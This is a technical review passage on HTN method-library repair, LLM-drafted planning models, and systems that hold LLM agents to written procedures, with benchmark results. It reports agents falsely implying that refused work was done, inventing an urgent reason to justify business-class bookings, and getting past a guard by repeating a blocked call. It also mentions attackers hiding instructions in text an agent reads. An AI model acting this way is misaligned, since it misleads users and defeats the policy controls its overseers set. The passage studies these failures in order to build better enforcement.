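A method library can pass the test without declaring any preconditions or effects for its compound tasks. Bercher and colleagues prove that any HTN problem can be rewritten to satisfy all four of their criteria without changing its solutions. The rewritten problem declares no preconditions or effects for compound tasks and puts each action inside its own compound task. A reviewer should therefore read the declarations before relying on a pass.

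### Correcting a library from examples

A reviewer who can't state a general rule may still recognise a good or bad plan. *Was Fixing This Really That Hard?* (Lin and Bercher, 2023) studies how a program could use such examples to correct a library. The reviewer lists plans that the library must allow and plans that it must not, and the program looks for changes to the methods that make the library satisfy both lists. It may add or remove an action in a method, or an ordering between two actions.

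Suppose the author of the original delivery library gives one example of each kind:

```
required:   reserve t1, move to l1, load p1, move to l3, unload p1,
            move home, free t1
forbidden:  reserve t1, move to l1, load p1, move to l3,
            move home, free t1
```

Adding a single action is enough, but it could go in either of two methods:

```
transport p  →  dispatch t, load p, move t, UNLOAD p, return t
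return t     →  UNLOAD p, move t home, free t
```

Both corrections allow the required plan and exclude the forbidden one. A person would choose the first, because a truck may have to return from a job that doesn't involve packages. Nothing in the program's input favors that correction until the author adds another required plan, in which a truck drives out and returns empty.

The smallest correction that satisfies the author's examples is sometimes absurd. In Oates's warehouse, suppose the author requires the plan "load, dispatch, hand over the paperwork, close the bay, reopen it" and forbids the same plan with the paperwork handed over while the bay is closed. Leaving aside method preconditions, which Lin and Bercher do not consider, satisfying both examples takes two changes. The program can remove the paperwork step from the shipping method and add it to the maintenance method, before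 the bay closes, but maintenance would then include handing over the papers for an order. If the author also requires a plan for shipping on a day without maintenance, no correction exists, because the problem comes from interleaving two separate tasks and the permitted changes only affect what happens within a method.

Lin and Bercher prove that finding a correction is NP-complete even if the author lists only required plans. This remains true if the program may do nothing except remove orderings. One might expect that case to be easy, since the program could simply remove them all, but it would still have to find out whether the methods could produce the plans. They trace the difficulty to three searches:

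- The program has to find out which methods could have led to the plan.
- It has to match the steps in the decomposition tree to the actions in the plan.
- It has to decide which method should contain each missing action.

If the author supplies the tree and the matching, only the last search remains. A program can then find a correction in polynomial time, unless it is allowed to add actions, in which case the problem is still NP-complete.

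Forbidden plans probably make the problem harder, because the program has to rule out every derivation of each one. Lin and Bercher prove that the problem with both lists is NP-hard and belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems a program could solve by guessing a solution and then checking it with instant answers to NP-complete questions.

### What repair tools have achieved

*Modeling Assistance for Hierarchical Planning* (Lin, Höller and Bercher, 2024) presents a working tool for correcting methods. The library's author gives the tool one plan that the library should allow, and the tool finds the fewest actions that must be added to the methods to make that plan possible. It does this by solving a new planning problem in which each addition carries a penalty, so the solution with the lowest total penalty contains the smallest correction. An addition counts only once, however often the plan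 uses the method. The tool handles only methods whose steps are totally ordered and whose variables have been replaced with particular objects.

To test the tool, the researchers took solved problems from 11 competition domains and removed each action in each method with a 30% probability, which produced 167 flawed libraries. The tool had 20 minutes for each library and found a smallest correction for 62 of them. It succeeded on all ten in the Entertainment domain but on none of the 20 in Transport or the 20 in Hiking. The researchers measured only how often the tool found a correction and how long it took, not whether the correction restored the original method. They suggest running the tool repeatedly, with the user rejecting unwanted corrections each time.

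Programs that correct actions instead of methods have had more success. *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* (Lin, Grastien and Bercher, 2023) reports that its program found a smallest correction within one second for all but one of the flawed domains tested. That program used only required plans. A later version, described in *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025), also accepts forbidden plans, called counter-examples. The user has to say which action should fail in each counter-example, which is easy to know if a robot has tried the plan and been unable to pick something up. The program found all the mistakes that the researchers had inserted by hand in two domains.

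The 2025 program changes only the preconditions and effects of actions, so it cannot correct a method. Its forbidden plans are ones that would not work in reality, whereas a method library also excludes workable plans that its author doesn't want. If someone listed hitch-hiking to San Francisco as forbidden, the program would change the hitch-hiking action to make the trip impossible, and the description of the world would then be false.

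Required plans carry a different risk. In *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans*, Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot look for the smallest set of changes that makes an example plan work, which can include removing a condition. If each shipping action requires an open bay and somebody mistakenly lists a plan that ships through a closed one, the smallest correction might well be to delete that safety condition.

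Language models can use information that these programs ignore, such as the meaning of an action's name. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) tested this in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, using 12 classical domains with random mistakes in the actions. They scored each model's corrections against the true ones, lowering the score for wrong or missing changes. The best model scored 0.87 out of 1, compared with 0.49 for a program that looks for the smallest correction and picks arbitrarily between equally small ones.

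But the best model's corrected domains passed only 82% of the example plans on average. Another model, which had access to the examples, averaged 92%. The conventional program's corrected domains pass all of them by design. An obvious way to combine the two is to have the language model propose corrections and the program reject any that fail an example.

### Keeping the experts' methods unchanged

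An owner who trusts the experts may want to extend a library without editing what they wrote. MethodRefine, the program in *Refining HTN Methods via Task Insertion with Preferences*, keeps every original method and adds improved copies. In one example, a package has to travel from a warehouse in city A to a shop in city B. The method for the air journey is to load the package onto a plane, fly and unload, which fails if the plane is somewhere else. MethodRefine first lets a planner insert the missing flight and then writes a new method that includes it:

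```
ship by air  →  load, fly, unload                        (original)
ship by air  →  fly plane to package, load, fly, unload  (added)
```

The planner can still use the original when the plane is already there.

The inserted flight could also go at the end of the truck journey to the airport. MethodRefine chooses between such places using a ranking of how likely each method is to be incomplete. In the experiments, the researchers ranked the most detailed tasks first, because they thought authors were most likely to overlook something there. This worked better than preferring general tasks or choosing at random. Adding a step to a general task tended to produce a method that fitted only the problem it came from.

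Researchers tested MethodRefine by removing steps from the methods of three domains, giving it 50 problems in each to learn from, and trying the resulting libraries on 50 more. It eventually needed only two new methods to solve every test problem when one action was missing from each method. With two missing, it learned more than ten methods in Blocks world and still did not solve every problem. HTN-MAKER, which starts without an expert's library, produced 87 methods for Logistics, 23 for Satellite and 92 for Blocks world. Many were redundant, but a reviewer would still have had to read them all.

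MethodRefine never removes a method, so the new library allows every plan that the old one did. This helps when a library allows too few plans, but MethodRefine cannot correct a library that allows too many. If it added a transport method with an unloading step to the delivery library, the planner could still use the faulty method.

### Libraries drafted by language models

A language model can also write the first draft of a whole library. Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 2,270 planning problems described in English. For each problem, they asked it for a classical description and, separately, for an HTN one with methods:

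| Stage | Classical drafts | HTN drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 2,270 | 2,270 |
| Software could extract the parts | 757 | 903 |
| Valid syntax | 461 | 30 |
| A planner found a plan | 401 | 17 |

Fewer than 1% of the HTN drafts led to a plan, compared with 18% of the classical ones. The English descriptions listed the actions but no procedures, so the model had to invent the methods. It also had only one attempt at each draft, with no error messages to learn from.

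Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model, and a current one would probably do much better, especially with feedback. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) reports that automatic feedback significantly improved classical planning domains written by language models. In every domain tested, at least one draft received a perfect score.

Drafts that software rejects do little harm. Puerta-Merino and colleagues also show a more worrying mistake, in which a method for moving a block to the table omits the step of taking the block off the pile. The draft has valid syntax and the planner finds a plan, so no error message appears. Comparing the plan with a known correct one doesn't reliably show whether the library is right, because a good library may produce a different plan and a bad one may produce the same plan by coincidence. As language models get better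 at syntax, mistakes of this kind will probably make up a larger share of the total.

Legality criteria could detect the missing step if the task's declared effects included the block no longer being on the pile. This works best if a person writes the declarations, because if the language model writes both the methods and the declarations, it may leave the same thing out of both.

In *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*, Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati describe four stages in the development of a planning model. An *initial* model still has syntax errors, a *compilable* one has correct syntax, and a *runnable* one can solve at least some of the intended problems. A *proven* model meets the requirements of its application, so someone has to decide what those requirements are before a library can be called proven. The 17 successful drafts are runnable at best, since some may describe a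 different problem from the one in the English text.

### Approving the library and later changes

The analysts whose work MVP automated helped write its methods. Chien says it was relatively straightforward for them to "articulate and accept" the rules, because the rules followed how they already approached problems. Method writers could also attach notes, which MVP could use to explain a finished script. This is a documented case from spaceflight of specialists accepting a method library for their own work, but their acceptance is not the same as formal approval by an authority responsible for the results. A badly processed picture is also less serious than a wrong medical treatment.

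An expert still has to judge whether a procedure is right, because the tools compare methods with what people have written, such as a goal, a declared effect or a list of plans. If the bus company stops selling tickets on board, the bus method will still pass the same checks, but the traveller won't be able to buy a ticket. Someone also has to choose between corrections that fit the same examples. Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati say that researchers have paid too little attention to how to make this choice.

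The library's owner also has to decide who may change it. The controls should cover axioms, action effects, navigation programs and the initial task list as well as methods, because editing any of them can change the plans. Repair tools and language models are another source of edits, so the file should record where each method came from and whether an expert has accepted it. Approval also has to be quick enough for normal use. The expert at NASA raised 22 issues in one week, and people may bypass a process that takes a month per issue.

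After a change, what the reviewer must check again depends on whether the change can add plans, remove them or both:

| Change | Possible result | Check again |
|---|---|---|
| Add a method, or remove an ordering or precondition | More plans | Rules and forbidden plans |
| Remove a method, or add an ordering or precondition | Fewer plans | Required plans |
| Add or remove an action within a method | Both | All of these |
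| Change an action's effects | Both | All of these, for every method that leads to the action |
| Switch to a planner with a different rule for method preconditions | More or fewer plans | All of these |

Even a change that only adds plans can affect existing work, because SHOP2 may now find one of the new plans first.

An engineer who is only tidying a library needs to confirm that its behaviour has not changed. *D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) offers a similar test for classical planning domains. The program checks whether two versions of a domain can solve the same problems with any set of objects. It took less than 43 seconds for each domain in the study, but it cannot always give an answer if several actions have the same effects.

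This test would be too weak for a method library. Adding the hitch-hiking method to the travel library would not change which cities the traveller could reach, but it would allow a plan that the author had excluded. The reviewer needs to know whether both versions allow the same plans. For totally ordered methods with recursion, checking this can be as hard as deciding whether two context-free grammars generate the same sentences, which no program can do for every pair of grammars. Without recursion, and with a fixed set of objects, each version allows finitely many plans, so a program could in principle compare the two sets.

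The reviewer can rerun the checks in the table and read every procedure that the change might affect. To find these procedures, the reviewer looks for all the methods that list the changed task as a subtask, then repeats the search for the tasks those methods carry out, up to the top of the library. If someone adds a method for dispatching a truck through the pedestrian area, every procedure that dispatches a truck can use it, including those that experts approved years earlier.

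## Language-model agents held to written procedures

Many organisations already have standard operating procedures (SOPs), written in ordinary prose for their staff. A planner cannot use an SOP until someone turns it into methods, but a language-model agent can read it directly. Such an agent is a language model that can use tools, for example programs that look up an account or book a flight. Usually the model picks a tool, reads the result and picks another, until it decides the task is finished. It may not follow the SOP it has read, so researchers have tried several ways of holding agents to procedures, most of them less strict than SHOP2's.

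### Procedures in the prompt and procedures in a program

The simplest approach is to put the SOP in the model's prompt. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that operate factory machines this way, so a user can change what a machine does by editing English sentences. When the SOP does not cover a situation, SHOP2 would report failure, but the agent usually improvises from common sense, and its commands are not always right.

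A programmer can instead write the procedure as an ordinary program that calls the model only at set points. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, compare the two designs on a small task, which is to fetch eight web pages, summarise each and write a report. A model that runs the task from a prompt may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. In the other design, the program contains the loop:

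```
for each of the eight pages:
    fetch the page
    have the model summarise it
put the summaries into a report
```

When a program loops over the pages, the model cannot skip one, though it may still write a bad summary. Qi and colleagues argue that a better model or prompt can never give the same guarantee, because the model may err at each step and the errors add up. If a model chooses correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets through 50 steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. This calculation overstates the problem for agents that notice and correct their own mistakes, but the loop covers every page whether or not they do.

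Qi and colleagues tested an agent of this kind on three parts of OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model, the agent completed 93.5% of the web browser tasks, 80.0% of those involving several applications and 100% of the operating-system tasks. The same model running its own loop, with up to 100 steps per task instead of 15, had scored 78.5%, 60.2% and 91.7%. Those scores came from a public leaderboard and the agents probably differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of what controls the loop.

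Programs also save money. According to *Progressive Crystallization* (2026), a workflow run by agents uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. A workflow that calls the model only to interpret or classify something uses 1,000 to 5,000, and one without a model uses none. The paper proposes extracting fixed workflows from records of agents' successful runs.

How tightly a program restricts the agent depends on what the model can do during each call. Qi and colleagues let the model use any tool the task needs, so the program guarantees that the required steps happen in order but does not prevent the model from taking other actions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, warns that an attacker can defeat the enforcement by changing the workflow rules, for example by hiding instructions in text that the model reads.

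### Task networks for agents

At the US Naval Research Laboratory, Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, gave agents actual HTNs. In their system, ProcLLM, the tasks are phrases in English and the methods are totally ordered, with no preconditions. The hand-written method for planning a trip is:

```
process user request  →  take notes on the request,
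                         choose a departing flight,
                         choose a returning flight,
                         choose an accommodation
```

The planner gives the model one subtask at a time. When the model signals that it has finished, a second language-model call compares the agent's files with a written description of the intended result, such as notes containing the number and price of a suitable flight. The planner moves on only if this check succeeds.

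The HTN restricts only the upper levels of the work. In two of the four benchmarks, the model can write a program that the system runs after every change, so the model can execute any code within a subtask. The methods may also leave out the hardest part of a task. In Blocks world, the hand-written method has the model take notes on the rules and the request, then work out how to unstack all the blocks. No subtask covers building the required stack, so the model has to plan that part itself.

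The agents had up to 100 turns per problem. Even these loose procedures helped a great deal:

| Benchmark | Model | Success without an HTN | Success with a hand-written HTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flights and a hotel (43 requests) | GPT-oss-120b | 0% | 39.5% |
| Two flights and a hotel (43 requests) | Nemotron 70b | 0% | 11.6% |
| Choosing a recipe (20 problems) | GPT-oss-120b | 0% | 25% |
| Choosing a recipe (20 problems) | Nemotron 70b | 50% | 80% |
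| Larger Blocks world problems | GPT-oss-120b | under 5% | 70% |

The fourth benchmark is a game in which units must surround a location. On one of its harder settings, a 20-billion-parameter model with an HTN did better than a 120-billion-parameter model without one. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote HTNs for this game and for Blocks world. These gave better results than using no HTN, but mixed results compared with the hand-written HTNs, which were generally more specific.

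Some of the gain came from making the agent take notes and had little to do with expert knowledge. The agent could see its notes and the output of its latest action, but not earlier outputs. Without an HTN, GPT-oss-120b often read the request, then the rules, then the request again, without taking notes, until it ran out of turns. An HTN subtask that required notes ended this loop. Hsiao and colleagues say that adding the same requirement to the overall goal also eased the problem in Blocks world.

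### Showing, instructing and refusing

ProcLLM changes several things at once, so its results do not show how strictly a system has to constrain the agent. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) varied only this strictness in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* In their simulated projects, a user gives the agent a purchasing plan in which some steps must wait for others. Over 44 messages, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, mentions finished steps again and explicitly orders one to be repeated. The agent should carry out each step once, when its prerequisites are complete, and repeat a step only on an explicit order.

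The table gives the share of 128 ten-step projects that each agent completed without a single mistake:

| What the agent received | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each reply | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan and the conversation | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Also an accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| An instruction for the current request instead of the checklist | 84% | 88% | 68% |
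| The same instruction, and a gate that refused forbidden steps | 98% | 95% | 98% |

An accurate checklist did not reliably stop the agent from repeating completed steps. In one project, the user mentioned an insurance certificate that the agent had already obtained. The agent replied that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed" and ordered the certificate again. Instructions worked better, but only when the agent followed them, which the larger model did more often.

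The gate does not rely on the agent to follow the procedure. A program that tried to carry out every request would score 99% with the gate in place, so the last row mostly measures whether the gate has the right record of the project. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, a monitor can only block actions, not force them. In the larger model's tests with the gate, 68 required steps never took place. The gate wrongly blocked 35 of them, the agent declined to do 17, and the agent entered a wrong code or order number for 16.

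The gate also has to match each message to the step it refers to. When another model reworded the messages, the share of correct matches fell from 100% to just under 98%, or about one error per project, and success with the gate fell from 100% to 78%. In another benchmark, PM-Bench, the agent has to recognise from free text when to act on an earlier intention. There the gate refused about 22 of the smaller model's choices per run, 17 of which were correct, and the model scored 55%, compared with 63% when it had only the conversation.

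Refusing an action can also mislead the user. At first, the gate notified the agent of a refusal only on the next turn, and in 70 of 86 cases the smaller model's reply read as though the work had been done. Notifying the agent immediately eliminated these false reports.

### One part of the procedure at a time

In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewriting an SOP as a program helps an agent, and whether guiding the agent through that program helps further. They used *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that simulates seven customer-service settings, such as a bank and a library. The agent should carry out some requests and refuse others whose conditions are not met. It passes only if it makes the right tool calls in a permitted order and leaves the database in the correct state.

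The benchmark already stores its rules in a formal notation and generates the English SOP from them. Yu and colleagues wrote a compiler that turns the same rules into a program in readable text, without using a language model. For a credit card application, the program is roughly:

```
collect the username, total assets and monthly income
check that the username exists
if it does not, refuse and cite the evidence
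apply for the credit card
report the result
```

Each agent received the rules in one of three forms: the official English text, the whole program, or the program with guidance during the run. The guidance system tracks the agent's position and shows the agent only its current part, about 570 characters instead of roughly 10,000. It records skipped checks but never blocks an action. Yu and colleagues chose not to block actions because customers change their minds and evidence may arrive in any of several valid orders. They add that irreversible actions still need a guard that can block them.

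The results for 125 Bank tasks were:

| Model | English text | Whole program | Program with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6% | 81.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2% | 86.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

Yu and colleagues left out nine tasks, most of them because of simulator faults. If all nine count as failures, the scores in the first row become 65.7%, 80.6% and 86.6%.

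Rewriting the procedure never did significant harm. Guidance helped the stronger models and hurt the weaker ones, in this setting and the others. Across all seven settings, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 58 tasks and lost 19 with guidance. Qwen2.5-7B gained 59 and lost 237 in the six settings where it was tested. When asked directly, the weaker models could nearly always identify their place in the program, so losing their place does not fully explain the harm. GPT-4o-mini often kept making checks after it had completed the request. Both weaker models date from 2024, so this harm may matter less to someone using a current model. The extra processing matters to everyone, because guidance roughly doubled the amount of text that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to process.

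### Advice and shields

A second model can also guide the agent from outside, as in the customer-service system described in *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026). GPT 5.4 turned each company policy into a workflow graph, and the researchers checked the graphs by hand without editing them. Before the agent answers a customer, the second model follows the graph to the first step the agent has not completed and sends the agent advice about it. A customer's claim to be eligible for something does not count until a tool confirms it.

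PolicyGuide blocks only the agent's first unauthorised attempt to change an account after each customer message. It then sends the agent new advice, but an agent that ignores the advice and immediately repeats the call will succeed.

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide on τ²-bench, which simulates customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They compared it with PolicyGuard, which checks only the calls that change an account. The table shows the share of tasks that a GPT 5.4 agent completed in all four attempts:

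| | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Telecom (114 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

The difference in Retail is too small to be significant. Telecom gained the most, probably because its procedures are long sequences of diagnosing a fault, telling the customer what to do and checking the result. Many of those steps don't change an account, so PolicyGuard never examines them.

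The agent did worse when given the graph without the outside guide than with no graph at all. On a smaller set of Retail tasks, it succeeded in all four attempts at 57.5% of tasks with no graph, 35.0% with the graph in its prompt and 72.5% with PolicyGuide. A model may not follow a procedure in its prompt, even a formal one.

Company manuals also contain rules that depend on the details of a tool call. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a travel manual. Staff must check the distance before booking, may not fly less than 500 km, and may book business class only if the reason is urgent and no economy seat is available. Agents without supervision often invented an urgent reason or never booked anything.

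To build MENTOR, Claude Opus 5 translates the manual into rules in temporal logic, plus conditions on the details of each call. One copy of the model writes the rules, another writes example runs and labels them as allowed or forbidden, and a third settles disagreements. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the copies does not prove that the translation is correct.

MENTOR then calculates which calls would make it impossible to finish the task within the rules, blocks them, and suggests a call that makes progress. For example, if the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, it receives the rule and a suggested distance check. MENTOR also prevents the agent from ending the task while a duty remains, such as making the booking, unless the agent has reached its call limit. If the operator can access the model's word-by-word probabilities, MENTOR can set the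 probability of a forbidden tool's name to zero.

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on two settings from SOPBench, under its earlier name, AgentOrca. These are the shares of tasks that agents completed correctly in all five attempts, with MENTOR's feedback in text form:

| Model | Bank, no shield | Bank, MENTOR | Healthcare, no shield | Healthcare, MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0% | 76% | 0% | 85% |
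| Qwen3 | 37% | 80% | 23% | 92% |
| Qwen3.6 | 82% | 90% | 87% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 | 33% | 80% | 15% | 82% |

MENTOR was also compared with three other guards on another benchmark, MANTRA. The other guards were less effective, often because they blocked a call without suggesting a better one and the agent kept repeating it. MENTOR's gains on MANTRA were smaller for some agents. In the retail setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 23% to 26%.

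*SOP-Bench* (2025) is a different benchmark with almost the same name as SOPBench. Anand and colleagues left it out of their main results because its scoring program does not read the details of tool calls, so it accepts some runs that break the rules.

### How these agents differ from SHOP2

None of these systems restricts an agent as SHOP2's methods restrict a planner:

| System | Can it act outside the procedure? | Who wrote the formal version? | What happens if the procedure does not fit? |
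|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP2 | No | Experts in the field | It reports failure |
| ProcLLM | Yes, within any subtask | Researchers or Gemini 2.5 Pro | The model handles a task that has no method |
| SOP program with guidance | Yes, but the log shows it | The benchmark's designers; a compiler rewrote it | The agent can depart from the program |
| PolicyGuide | Yes, by ignoring advice | GPT 5.4, with researchers checking | The agent can carry on without following the advice |
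| MENTOR | Yes, if no rule forbids it | Claude Opus 5 | It may block correct calls until the agent reaches the limit |
| Project gate | Not by carrying out a step its record forbids | The agent's own model, from the user's plan | It refuses the step, and the agent cannot override it |

MENTOR is closer to TLPlan than to SHOP2, since its rules state what the agent must and must not do and allow everything else. If the agent had a tool for hiring a limousine and the manual did not mention limousines, MENTOR would let the agent use the tool.

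Like ChatHTN, ProcLLM passes a task to a language model when the task has no method. But ChatHTN's planner tests the preconditions of every proposed action, while ProcLLM relies on another language-model call to judge whether the result is good enough.

In most of these systems, a language model wrote at least some of the formal procedures, which carries the same risks as having one write a method library. A gate enforces translation mistakes as strictly as the real rules. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the models almost always extracted the original prerequisites correctly, but when the user changed them during the project, the models got the new ones right only 81% to 98% of the time, depending on the test.

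Like a BDI agent, a language-model agent may discover a gap in its procedures only as it works, perhaps after it has charged a customer's card. MENTOR reduces this risk by blocking calls that leave no permitted way to finish, but it can look ahead only by using the rules Claude wrote. It also doesn't control what the agent says to people.

### Following the procedure and getting the right result

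The ProcLLM and OSWorld experiments scored task success by the final result, so they do not show whether an agent followed a procedure that mattered for its own sake. SOPBench, the simulated projects and MENTOR's tests require an agent both to follow the rules and to complete the permitted work.

In Yu and colleagues' tests of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, almost all of the improvement was in correct refusals, which rose from 68.6% with the English text to 93.0% with the program and 100% with guidance. Success on requests that the agent should carry out hardly changed, at 74.4%, 71.8% and 76.9% respectively.

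The main PolicyGuide scores concern outcomes, including whether the agent refused forbidden changes, but not the order of its steps. Kang and colleagues therefore wrote separate rules for 40 Telecom tasks. The agent had to identify the customer, diagnose the fault before trying to fix it, obtain consent, make corrections in the right order and check the result. Two researchers drew up the rules independently and then reconciled them. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of runs:

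| | Right outcome (of 160 runs) | Right outcome and every rule followed |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | 79 | 28 |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 |

Even with PolicyGuide, 52 of the 142 successful runs broke at least one rule. With PolicyGuard, the agent reached the right outcome in nine more runs than without a guide, but followed the whole procedure in seven fewer.
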